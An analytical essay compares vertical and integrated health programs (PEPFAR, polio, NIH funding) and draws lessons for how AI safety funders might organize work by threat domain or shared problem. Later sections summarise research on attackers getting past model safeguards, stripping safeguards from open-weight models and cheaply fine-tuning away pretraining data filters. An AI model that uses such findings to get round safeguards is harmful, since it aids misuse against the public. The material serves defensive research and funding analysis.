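Fuller integration did worse in Tanzania and Nepal. At the Tanzanian truck stops, peer educators referred women with signs of infection to a routine clinic, a special clinic that opened after hours twice a week, or a team that visited every three months. The routine clinic was slightly cheaper, at $11 per patient against $11.50 and $12 for the other two, but far fewer women went to it. In Nepal, the share of people who knew about family planning rose from 29 to 55 percent under the separate program, but only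 from 23 to 28 percent under general services.

Dudley and Garner concluded that full integration probably reduces knowledge and use of particular services and may not improve health. "Probably" is a little strong, since the evidence for lower use comes from seven truck stops and the evidence for less knowledge from four districts, and they graded both low. The special clinics in Tanzania also offered more privacy and different hours, so a routine clinic that opened in the evening might have done as well. The Zimbabwean trial was much more rigorous, but it is weak evidence about integration itself because the program also included peer education, condoms and income-generating projects.

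All nine studies tested changes in how staff delivered care. None tested a change in governance or funding, which are two of the four respects in which a program can be vertical. The trials therefore offer a ministry some evidence on whether nurses should offer HIV tests, but almost none on whether to merge its malaria budget with its clinic budget.

A second review, of different studies, reached a somewhat more favorable result. Atun, de Jongh and colleagues (2011), in *Integration of priority population, health and nutrition interventions into health systems*, screened 8,274 citations and kept 12 studies. Four were about the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness, a WHO and UNICEF strategy that trains health workers to assess a sick child for several diseases at once. In Tanzania, workers in districts with the strategy classified 63 percent of children's illnesses correctly, against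 38 percent in districts that handled each disease separately. A correctly managed visit cost about $4 instead of $26. The death rate of young children was also 13 percent lower, but a gap that size could easily have arisen by chance.

The other eight studies, from Britain and the United States, covered mental illness and addiction. In a Californian trial, patients whose addiction came with related medical problems were more likely to stay abstinent if one unit treated both (69 percent, against 55 percent with separate care). Patients without such problems did no better in the combined unit. Among older American veterans with major depression, symptoms improved less when general clinics provided the treatment than when specialists did. Atun and colleagues drew no general conclusion about integration from such a mixed set of studies.

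Dudley and Garner had left out the childhood illness strategy because they regarded it as a package of vertical interventions. Whether some of the best evidence for integration counts therefore depends on the definition of integration. An earlier review, published by Atun's group in 2010, found few programs that were wholly vertical or wholly integrated. According to *Integrating the Prevention and Control of Rheumatic Heart Disease*, the group also stressed the lack of evidence that more integrated programs are always more effective.

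### PEPFAR and deaths from all causes

The US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) is the largest case of a donor putting billions of dollars into one disease, and trials in a few clinics cannot show the effects of funding on that scale. PEPFAR began in 2003 and concentrated at first on 15 "focus" countries. It pays for HIV testing, prevention and treatment, which it delivered mostly through vertical programs in its early years. It also pays for laboratories and for training health workers.

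In 2012 Bendavid and colleagues published the best-known estimate of its effect. They compared adult deaths in nine African focus countries and 18 other African countries, using household surveys that recorded the deaths of respondents' siblings. In 2003 about 8 in every 1,000 adults died in each group. By 2008 the rate was 4.1 in the focus countries and 6.9 in the others.

They compared the *change* in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. This cancels out permanent differences between the groups and shocks that affect both equally. It assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the program. *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality* (Hein, Bagenda and Luo, 2020) repeated the analysis and confirmed that the odds of an adult dying fell about 16 percent more in the focus countries, with a plausible range of 1 to 28 percent.

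Duber and colleagues found no such effect in 2010, using national averages for 2000 and 2006. When Hein and colleagues restricted the survey data to those years, their estimate barely changed, at 13 percent, but was no longer statistically significant. The disagreement seems to come mainly from Duber's cruder data and shorter period. The effect is easy to believe, since HIV drugs keep people alive and a program that supplied them on this scale should have reduced deaths.

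Other studies, with a co-author from the US health policy organization KFF, cover more countries but are harder to interpret. Gaumer, Luan and colleagues compared 90 recipient countries with 67 others in *Assessing the impact of the president's emergency plan for AIDS relief* (2024). They estimated that PEPFAR reduced deaths from all causes by 10 to 21 percent between 2004 and 2018. The lowest estimate came from a model that adjusted for each year's health spending by governments, households and other donors, which cut the estimated reduction from 2.1 to 1.1 deaths per 1,000 people. PEPFAR may itself have changed what others spent, so the lower estimate isn't necessarily the better one.

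The comparison countries differed greatly from the recipient countries. In 2004 their average HIV prevalence was 0.2 percent, against 3 percent in the recipient countries, so they had little AIDS mortality to reduce. Their life expectancy was 71 years, against 61. Their women also had fewer children, 2.6 on average against 4.0, so their populations were probably aging faster, and aging raises the number of deaths per 1,000 people even when health is improving. Gaumer and colleagues did find parallel trends before 2004, but the trends could have diverged afterward without any program if the epidemic peaked and declined in the recipient countries.

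The newest estimate is far larger and has the same weakness. In *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries*, Crown, Stenoien and colleagues (2026) calculated that PEPFAR averted 84.6 million deaths in 30 countries between 2004 and 2022. The usual figure, based on HIV deaths alone, is 26 million. If both were right, the program would have prevented more than twice as many deaths from other causes as from HIV. The total includes about 670,000 deaths averted in 2004, when the program was just starting, though that year's estimate was not statistically significant. Crown and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate PEPFAR's effect from that of other health and development programs in the same countries. The 84.6 million figure is better read as a measure of how much faster mortality fell in these countries than as a count of lives PEPFAR saved.

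### Did HIV money help or harm other services?

Studies of PEPFAR have found both good and bad spillovers. *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries* (Gaumer, Crown and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favorable results, using the same 157 countries. In its adjusted models, PEPFAR raised the share of children vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough by 7 to 9 percentage points and reduced deaths of children under five by 21 to 27 per 1,000 births, from an average of 79. HIV caused only about 5 percent of child deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2003, so most of a fall that large would have to be a spillover. The study found no harm on any of seven measures.

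This could happen in several plausible ways. PEPFAR has trained about 340,000 health workers. Gaumer and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians whom PEPFAR paid to work only on HIV spent 30 to 40 percent of their time on general care. The program also brought pregnant women into clinics where they could get other services.

The estimated effects are presumably too large. Gaumer's group divided the recipients into three sets of 30 by aid per person. The spending and population figures in their 2024 paper work out to about $43 per inhabitant over 15 years for the top set and about 22 cents for the bottom set. Yet one of the adjusted models estimates a 9-point rise in vaccination for the bottom set, compared with 8 for the top set, and a fall in child deaths of about 20 per 1,000, compared with 38. Twenty-two cents per person cannot have produced those gains, so something else must have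 been improving child health faster in the recipient countries than in the comparison countries. It presumably accounts for part of the apparent effect in the top set as well.

Some of the models also provide only weak evidence of a spillover, because mortality was already on a different path before PEPFAR arrived. In the version that allows for each country's starting date, this was true of maternal mortality, and of child mortality except in the countries that received the most aid or planned most closely with PEPFAR.

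Grépin (2012), in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery of different...*, found more mixed effects of HIV aid in sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010. In some countries the aid crowded out childhood vaccination, especially where health workers were scarcest. It may also have increased some maternal services, such as blood tests during pregnancy. This pattern makes sense because a laboratory set up for HIV can run other blood tests at little extra cost, but a nurse who moves to an HIV clinic can no longer vaccinate children.

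Other studies are just as divided. *PEPFAR programs linked to more deliveries in health facilities by African women* (2012) covered 257 facilities in eight countries. Women without HIV were more likely to give birth in a health facility where HIV programs had more patient services or more infrastructure support. Gaumer and colleagues review one study in which three of four vaccination measures were higher in PEPFAR countries, and another in which more HIV aid was associated with less money for malaria.

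Some claims have been stronger than the data supported. A 2012 press release said that HIV funding in Rwanda "does not undermine" care for other diseases. Glassman and Silverman (2012), writing for the Center for Global Development, replied that the underlying study had serious limitations and showed only some differences between rural facilities with and without HIV services.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that HIV programs damaged other services everywhere, as some critics had feared, and likely that the effect depends on which resource is scarce. Grépin's finding about health workers is the most useful of these because it predicts where the harm will occur.

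### Polio campaigns and routine vaccination

Polio campaigns are a clearer test of crowding out because they use many of the same people as routine vaccination. In *The impact of polio eradication on routine immunization and primary health care*, Closser, Cox and colleagues (2014) combined a statistical analysis of vaccination and maternal care with interviews, observation and documents from seven countries in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The statistical analysis found no compelling evidence of widespread benefit or harm from the campaigns.

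The fieldwork helps explain why the study found no widespread effect. In many places the campaigns had improved disease surveillance and vaccine refrigeration, but only where policymakers took the initiative to use polio resources that way. Interrupted services and public annoyance occurred mainly in districts with many campaigns a year. Good and bad effects in different districts can cancel out in an average, so individual districts may still have been affected. *Methods for evaluating the impact of vertical programs on health systems* (Closser, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) lists the Gates Foundation's polio program among its authors' affiliations, so the people who planned the study were not all outsiders. Still, an advocate would not have chosen to report a null result with documented harms.

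*Contribution of Global Polio Eradication Initiative–Funded Personnel* surveyed staff paid by the initiative in ten countries. They said they spent 46 percent of their time on polio, 22 percent on routine immunization, and most of the rest on measles, new vaccines and other health programs. Only 467 of almost 28,000 staff took part, and Nsubuga, Masiira and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of the polio eradication initiative on the operations and outcomes*, warn that polio staff are likely to overstate their work for other programs. Even accurate figures would measure effort rather than results. They would not show whether a polio officer who spends a fifth of the week on routine vaccination raises coverage more than a vaccinator hired for the same salary would.

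### What the US aid cuts exposed

In January 2025 the US government abruptly froze foreign aid. It later dissolved USAID, one of the main agencies that carried out PEPFAR, and many HIV services stopped or shrank. In *Impact of PEPFAR Funding Cuts on HIV Programme Performance and Outcomes*, Luke and Konah (2026) reviewed 21 studies and reports from the first year. South Africa lost more than 8,000 PEPFAR-supported health workers. Across the region, the disruption affected all six of WHO's health system components, including staff, medical supplies, information systems and services.

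Estimates of the eventual harm to patients still rest partly on models. In one model that Crown and colleagues cite, halving PEPFAR's spending in South Africa would cause 286,000 additional HIV infections over ten years, and ending it would cause 565,000.

External donors supplied 74 percent of Zambia's AIDS funding in 2006, according to *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non- HIV priority services in Zambia*. In Uganda, the government spent less than 3 percent of its health budget on HIV. *Understanding the persistence of vertical (stand-alone) HIV clinics in the health system* reports that clinic managers there saw PEPFAR's way of funding as one reason separate HIV clinics had survived. PEPFAR recruited health workers specifically for HIV and sent its support through partner organizations.

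The cuts mostly show the danger of relying on one donor, rather than a weakness of vertical programs. A general clinic that got three-quarters of its budget from the US government would have been in the same trouble. Vertical organization probably made the damage harder to repair, since a health ministry cannot easily absorb staff who were never on its payroll. But earmarked money may have lasted longer than general aid would have, because HIV programs had supporters in the US Congress, though none of these studies can establish whether it did.

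The cuts could also hurt patients without HIV. If clinicians on HIV salaries spent a third of their time on general care, patients lost that care when the clinicians lost their jobs. The freeze offers a better test of spillovers than most earlier studies had, because its timing had nothing to do with health conditions in any recipient country. If PEPFAR raised vaccination coverage by 7 points or more, coverage should now drop in the countries that relied on PEPFAR most. But the US government cut other health aid at the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any drop came from the PEPFAR cuts.

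### How much the evidence can support

The most serious problem with the national studies is that donors choose where to work. They may choose the countries with the worst epidemics, which makes a program look bad, or the countries with governments that can spend money well, which makes it look good. Death rates may also start to change before a program begins. *Mortality changes after grants from the Global Fund*, a study of an international fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, found that adult deaths had been rising in the countries that later received the most money. The rise slowed just before the grants began and then became a decline. In the countries that received the least, deaths were falling throughout. The grants may well have saved many lives, but the turnaround had partly begun before they did, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of it to the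 fund.

Funders and policymakers also influence what researchers measure. Dudley and Garner note that the topics of their nine studies probably follow the policy priorities of each period: family planning in the 1980s, sexually transmitted infections in the 1990s and HIV after that. Only one study measured patient satisfaction, with a yes-or-no question, and only two reported any costs. Convenience and efficiency are two of the main reasons for integrating services, so the studies largely missed the benefits that supporters expect. National studies are similarly biased toward deaths and vaccination rates, which governments and donors already track. No national database records that a woman in labor waited longer because the midwife was at an HIV training course.

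More trials would help only to a limited extent. Researchers have randomized clinics, but they cannot randomly assign countries to have a disease program for twenty years. The studies in the Cochrane review lasted between four months and four years, while much of the argument for general services is that they remain after a campaign ends.

The evidence is strong enough to act on for one kind of integration, which is adding a well-defined task to a service that people already use. Randomized trials in three countries found that this increases the number of people who receive what is added. There is also good evidence that a large vertical program can sharply reduce deaths from its target disease when it has an effective treatment to deliver, as PEPFAR did. We can be only moderately confident that spillovers vary with local conditions and become harmful where staff are scarce or campaigns are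 very frequent, because the evidence comes from a few observational studies, though their findings are consistent.

The studies are too few and too weak to support a conclusion about full integration. They give no reason to expect that merging a working program into general services will improve health, and some reason to expect that fewer people will use the program at first. No trial has lasted long enough to show whether separate programs are better in the long run.

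## How far the health evidence applies to AI

Even a firm answer about clinics would help an AI safety funder only if the two fields were alike in the ways that produced the answer. The argument from health to AI has three premises:

1. Disease programs and general services had different effects, and researchers know roughly what these were.
2. The effects had identifiable causes, such as an effective drug, a shortage of nurses or the cost of building clinics.
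3. The same causes are at work in AI safety.

Health researchers know the effects of add-on services and of PEPFAR fairly well, but they know very little about the effects of full integration. The causes they propose are mostly plausible. Whether the same causes operate in AI safety is much less certain, because the two fields differ in at least four important ways.

### Known treatments and unsolved problems

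PEPFAR reduced deaths because HIV drugs already worked and the program could get them to patients. Much of AI safety has no equivalent to those drugs. For example, nobody has a method that reliably makes a model honest, so an alignment program has no such method to distribute. *AI Safety Report 2026* (heise online, 2026), which summarizes an international scientific assessment, lists unpredictable new capabilities and poor understanding of how models work among the obstacles to managing AI risks.

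This difference favors work on shared problems. The main strength of a vertical program is delivering remedies, which matters less when there are few to deliver, and a discovery about how models learn could help in every domain. Walsh and Warren's ranking placed diseases lower if nobody knew how to control them. That rule is meant for choosing which treatments to fund, and it is a poor guide to research, which aims to find ways to control such problems. For example, a funder who applied it to AI would rank alignment below cyber defense because some remedies already exist for cyber defense.

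The clinic trials are more relevant to AI safety work that applies existing methods, such as running established tests on each new model or keeping filters up to date. If a company already runs safety tests before each release, adding a chemistry test is like offering HIV tests at a tuberculosis clinic. More models will probably get the test, but testing alone won't make them safer.

### Opponents who adapt

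Mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT through natural selection, but people who want to misuse an AI model can deliberately look for ways around its safeguards. They can read the developer's policy, try a request, and rephrase it if it fails. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a project chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that in tests, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

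If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a safeguard that blocks 93 percent of attempts still lets in about half of the attackers who try ten times, since 0.93 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly one half. A vaccine that protected 93 percent of people, by contrast, would have stopped smallpox from spreading, because the virus would have reached too few unprotected people to keep going.

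Adaptation is a reason to share work on how strong protections are, and to divide work on what to protect by domain. A trick that gets a model to ignore its refusal training may work for both malware and toxins, so it makes sense for one team to study such tricks for everyone. But it takes a chemist to see that answering a harmless-looking question would give a poisoner the missing step.

Adaptation also weakens a traditional argument for campaigns, which is that they can end. The smallpox campaign could end in 1980, but a cyber team has to keep working because someone can always attempt another attack. A funder should therefore budget for the team as a permanent service.

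### One fix for every user

Walsh and Warren objected to general services mainly because of their cost, since someone has to build and staff clinics within reach of every village. A company that runs its AI model on its own computers can retrain it once and give all its users the new version the same day.

In health, the cost of reaching people counted more heavily against general services than against single-disease programs. That cost nearly disappears in AI. Both kinds of safety work benefit, since a filter against one threat can reach everyone as quickly as a fix for a shared problem, but work on shared problems benefits more. The expense in AI is finding the fix, which may well be greater for a shared problem than for a single filter.

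The advantage covers only the company's own users. Other developers have to adopt the fix separately, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that people can modify such models to get around their built-in safeguards. By late 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. So within about a year, an ability that a leading company has made safe in its own model may be available elsewhere without the protection.

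Organizing by threat domain therefore makes more sense when a model's weights are public, because the remaining defenses are mostly outside the model and specific to one kind of harm. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to produce dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used, and software makers can fix the flaws that an AI system would exploit. These defenses have little in common, and aligning a chatbot better would not provide either of them.

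### Change within months

The smallpox program could use the same basic vaccine throughout, but AI safety teams work on systems that change within months. This affects both arrangements. A list of threats goes out of date, as the UK AI Security Institute's changes to its teams between 2025 and 2026 suggest. A test for one ability loses its value once every new model passes it, while a good statistical method for testing remains useful.

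Research on shared problems can take years, while a domain team may build a usable filter in weeks. If models gain a dangerous ability before alignment research produces results, the filter is the only protection available. Rapid change therefore favors domain work for immediate protection and shared work for tools that will outlast current models. A funder who expects the most dangerous systems within two years should give filters a larger share of funding than one who expects them in fifteen.

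Rapid change also makes the ability to move people between teams valuable, but moving them can be expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study. Even a small change of topic required substantial funding, although the scientists who took up targeted grants may have been productive enough to offset the cost. Switching is probably less expensive for AI researchers, since cyber and alignment teams often work on the same models with similar software.

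### Medical research as a closer comparison

Much AI safety work is research, so the NIH is a better comparison than a vaccination campaign. It has 27 institutes and centers, most of them devoted to a disease or a part of the body, and Congress gives each its own budget. *Estimating the NIH Efficient Frontier* reports that ten institutes with clear disease missions received $21 billion in 2005, or 74 percent of the total.

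The NIH is less vertical in how it judges research. About 180 panels of scientists score and rank the applications, and each panel covers a scientific topic, such as cell signaling, across many diseases. Each institute must fund the applications assigned to it in order of rank until its money runs out.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used this rule to find out what the money achieves. Applications just above and just below an institute's cutoff are likely to be about equally good, so which of them get funded is close to luck. Simply comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones would be misleading, because governments and companies both invest in promising fields.

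Azoulay and colleagues divided NIH research into 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific topic and year, and looked at the applications within 25 places of each cutoff. If luck decided these cases, half should have received money. In a worked example with a narrower window, five $2 million cancer applications on cell signaling fall near the cutoff. The expected funding is $5 million, but only two are funded, so the field gets $4 million and has a "windfall" of minus $1 million. Tumor physiology gets $6 million instead of the expected $5 million. They then estimated whether fields with larger windfalls led to more patents. They also confirmed that a field's windfalls in the previous and following years did not predict its current funding, as they might have if windfalls reflected the field's promise.

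To find the patents, they identified the papers that each grant had supported, added papers on similar subjects, and counted the company patents that cited any of these papers. A patent counted whatever disease it concerned and whenever it appeared, so diabetes funding could get credit for a patent on heart stents.

An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 5.3. Separate calculations by disease estimated 1.4 more patents in the funded area and 2.2 in other areas. These add up to more than 2.7, so they do not divide the total exactly. They put 61 percent of the benefit outside the funded area. A simpler method that does not use the windfalls puts it at 46 percent, so the data support no estimate more precise than "about half."

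Patents are also an indirect measure of health improvements. The same $10 million produced only 0.08 additional patents on drugs in late trials or on the market.

Studies of scientific papers also found large spillovers. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) compared 1.25 million pairs of grants and resulting papers, using software trained to sort papers into the NIH's own research categories. In 70 percent of the pairs, the paper had at least one category that the grant did not, or 58 percent after similar categories were merged. But only 13 percent of papers shared no category with their grant. *Cross-disease spillover from research funding* (Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) examined 337,573 such pairs for four diseases and found that in most of them the paper was on a different disease from the grant. The three studies share some authors, and only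 the patent study provides much evidence about cause and effect.

### Why both sides can cite the spillovers

Americans have argued over directed research since the 1940s. Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report shaped postwar science policy, held that medical progress often comes from unexpected sources. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted research aimed at social and economic goals. Aslan and colleagues thought their results gave some support to both views.

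People who favor disease labels can argue that the labels do little harm if spillovers are large. Congress may fund cancer research more readily than cell biology, but the cancer institute can still pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps aging researchers. RNA vaccines are an example. *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* reports $1.65 billion in grants. The infectious-disease institute supplied $1.08 billion and the cancer institute $512 million, while the institute for general medical sciences supplied only $5.5 million. Yet 46 of the 178 grants were mainly for RNA technology itself, which can be used against many diseases.

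Someone who favors general research could take the same spillovers as evidence that a grant's disease label is a poor guide to which diseases will benefit. If half the patents from cancer funding concern other diseases, doubling the cancer budget is an imprecise way to fight cancer. Coburn and colleagues make a similar point about neglected diseases, which need more research funding but may not get all of the benefit from it. On this view, a funder should choose projects for their scientific value and give less weight to the label.

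Both arguments are reasonable, and the NIH studies can't settle which is right because none compares the NIH with a version of itself organized by scientific topic. The spillovers may even depend on the panels, which judge work on many diseases together. In June 2025 the Trump administration proposed merging the NIH's 27 institutes and centers into eight (Axios, 2025). A merger would allow a rough comparison, but the same proposal would have cut the budget by nearly half, according to Senator Patty Murray, and the effects of the merger would be hard to separate from those of the cut.

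Knowledge may also spread less than it should even where spillovers occur. *Cross-pollination of research findings, although uncommon, may accelerate discovery of human disease genes* examined the literature on 193 genetic disorders over fifteen years. Researchers used each other's findings in only about 10 percent of pairs of related diseases, although many pairs shared a large number of genes. Researchers in fields that did borrow published discoveries faster, but this is a correlation, and those in more active fields may both borrow more and publish faster.

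Spillovers could be larger or smaller in AI safety than in medicine. They could be larger because a biology team and a cyber team often study the same model, whereas cancer and diabetes researchers study different illnesses. They could be smaller because medical researchers publish most of their results, while biosecurity and cyber teams have good reason to keep some of theirs secret, since findings that get out may help attackers as well as colleagues. The UK institute, for example, withheld the details of its dual-use science work.

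Spillovers may also come too late. Only 20 percent of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 led within ten years to research that a patent cited. AI research moves much faster, but a funder who counts on the cyber team's work to help with alignment still has to ask whether it will help in time.

The NIH evidence gives funders a reason to consider what a team studies and shares, not just its name. It does not show whether it is better to label budgets by threat domain or by shared core problem.

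### Which lessons carry over

The health evidence is most useful to AI safety on staffing and management, and least useful on costs.

| Lesson from health | Does it apply to AI safety? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New programs can harm existing work where staff are scarce | Yes | A security expert who joins an alignment team leaves the cyber team short |
| Rigid central plans fail when conditions change | Yes | AI changes faster than malaria did |
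| Relying on one donor is dangerous | Yes | Researchers need salaries as much as nurses do |
| A focused program can sharply reduce its target | In part | It needs a remedy that works, and attackers look for ways around it |
| Adding a task to an existing service gets more of it done | In part | This fits routine testing and monitoring better than research |
| Research money for one target also produces general knowledge | In part | Teams have to share what they learn, and some of it is dangerous to share |
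| General services cost too much to reach everyone | No | One update to a hosted model reaches all its users |
| A successful campaign can eradicate its target and close | No | New attackers and new models keep appearing |

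## Measurable results as a reason to work by threat

One argument for organizing AI safety by threat is that funders may be able to see progress, as donors to the smallpox campaign could when cases fell. A threat domain has a harm that people can define, such as a novice making a pathogen with a model's help. Existing experts on that harm can set a target that outsiders can check, for example that a model should do no better than chance on questions about dangerous viruses. Visible progress toward the target then attracts money and staff. A team trying to make models honest has no agreed target of this kind, so its funder may wait years without knowing whether the work is going well.

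Measuring results also lets a team see when it has failed, which may matter more than the money. Biosecurity and software security are good places to check both claims, because teams in these fields have published detailed numbers since 2025.

### Filtering dangerous material out of training data

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) covers five safeguards. One is pretraining data filtering, which keeps dangerous texts out of a model's training data. The others are further training, monitoring, access control and tests before release.

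In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. A program first searched every document for terms common in texts on dangerous biology. It flagged documents with enough of these terms and kept the rest, about 92 percent. A small model trained on expert-labeled examples then judged the flagged documents. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped this model and removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

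The standard test for this knowledge is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. It turned out to be a poor measure, because someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was intact.

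The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text. A few hundred steps can undo most protections that a developer adds after training. But when the researchers included a passage with the answer in the prompt, a filtered model used it. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this, though no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can already find the right passage may not gain much from the model.

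The UK AI Security Institute's protein study gives the clearest numbers, and it found that filtering was selective but not necessarily durable. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. One task was to predict how a mutation changes a protein's function. Between the smallest model and the largest, the filtered models improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much on viral ones. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

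Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may become a major obstacle for attackers, since collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Most protein sequences, however, are already public. A filter's durability therefore depends mostly on how scarce the removed material is, and judging that takes someone who knows the domain. This judgment matters because developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

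The averages in the protein study also obscure large differences between virus families. Filtering lowered the largest model's average accuracy on viral mutations by 0.124 on a correlation scale that runs from −1 to 1. Most of that drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the drop was 0.018. A funder who saw only the average might overestimate the filter's effect on influenza.

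The argument for working by threat holds up fairly well so far. Within fourteen months, researchers showed that a safeguard filter worked on a language model, tested it on a different kind of model, and quantified how hard it was to break. A team without a measurable target could have kept trusting its filter for much longer.

However, filtering may not work for shared problems. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering would help in domains that depend on specialized knowledge but would do little to make a model honest.

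### Repairing software and proving it safe

The numbers are larger in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organizations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table tracks the flaws rated high or critical in severity, as of May 22, 2026.

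| Stage | Flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate of serious flaws | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 went to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Among flaws of all severities, the share known to be patched was even lower, at about 6 percent. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes Anthropic's figures for the same day as 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects, of which 97 were known to be patched.

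The count is early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also says maintainers are overloaded, and that some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Organizations that repaired their own code did much better. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. In a separate effort, the security firm Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 potential bugs in open-source projects by August 2026, and maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23 percent.

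A funder could truthfully describe Glasswing's open-source work using either the first or the last row of the table. The first row is more impressive but mostly measures the model's skill at finding flaws, while the last is closer to what protects people. Managers who aimed only to maximize the number of flaws found would have had no reason to help volunteers write patches, even though patching had become the bottleneck. Anthropic published the low number in the last row and supported a group that helps maintainers. About 150 more organizations have since joined the program, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

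Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of certain kinds, which finding and patching flaws one by one cannot do. It proves that the program behaves correctly on every input within stated limits. Such proofs used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

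A proof is about as measurable as a safety result can be, because a computer can check it and nobody has to wait for an attack. The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) apply only to 239 test programs, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of computer. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory. But software can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing, such as accept a forged certificate. One of the flaws that Glasswing found, in a cryptography library called wolfSSL, let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a bank's website.

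### Defenses outside the model

Neither the patches nor the proofs change an AI model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most protection against misuse should also leave the model unchanged. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employee may ask one model to summarize public profiles and another to write a persuasive email. Each task is innocent by itself, and only the criminal's own software connects them. Accepting such requests would help the criminal, but a model that refused them all would be useless to honest marketers.

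They conclude that the main defenses belong where an attack arrives. For fraudulent email, that means spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, it means checks on people who buy materials or order DNA. They think alignment still hinders casual attackers but cannot be the primary defense.

Narayanan and Kapoor derive from this a general policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. They sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects institutions such as the free press, the second builds the capacity to respond, for example through technical expertise in government, and the third consists of direct defenses and early warning systems. They expect these three to help however AI develops. The fourth group includes the open release of models, which spreads defensive tools widely but might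 make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend it more cautiously.

Defenses of this kind can be tested too. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four programs that DNA suppliers can use to spot dangerous orders, using short pieces of sequences for AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Two reliably caught pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), exceeding the standard in the US government's framework. The other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still warns that screening by sequence may not keep up with AI-designed proteins and that other approaches are urgently needed.

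Resilience is hard to classify as vertical or horizontal. Most defenses are vertical, since an email filter does nothing against a biological virus, but each works against many causes of the same harm. A patched power grid is safer from a human hacker, a criminal with an AI model and a misaligned AI agent, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defenses to help against misalignment. For them, this makes misalignment a weaker reason for a separate program on shared problems. Their argument works for harms that have a known point of attack, but it is much weaker for an AI system that people have put in charge of the defenses.

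*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the same two authors, calls Glasswing important but insufficient and says that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended. It suggests that governments have neglected resilience because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate over years, while restricting AI companies requires only one decision. Yet a government could easily count the hospitals that install patches on time. This is evidence against part of the argument from measurement, since measurable work evidently attracts money only if some organization is responsible for the results.

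People can support resilience without believing that AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology* calls that view "deeply wrong" but accepts that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct, since a more dangerous technology makes strong defenses more necessary.

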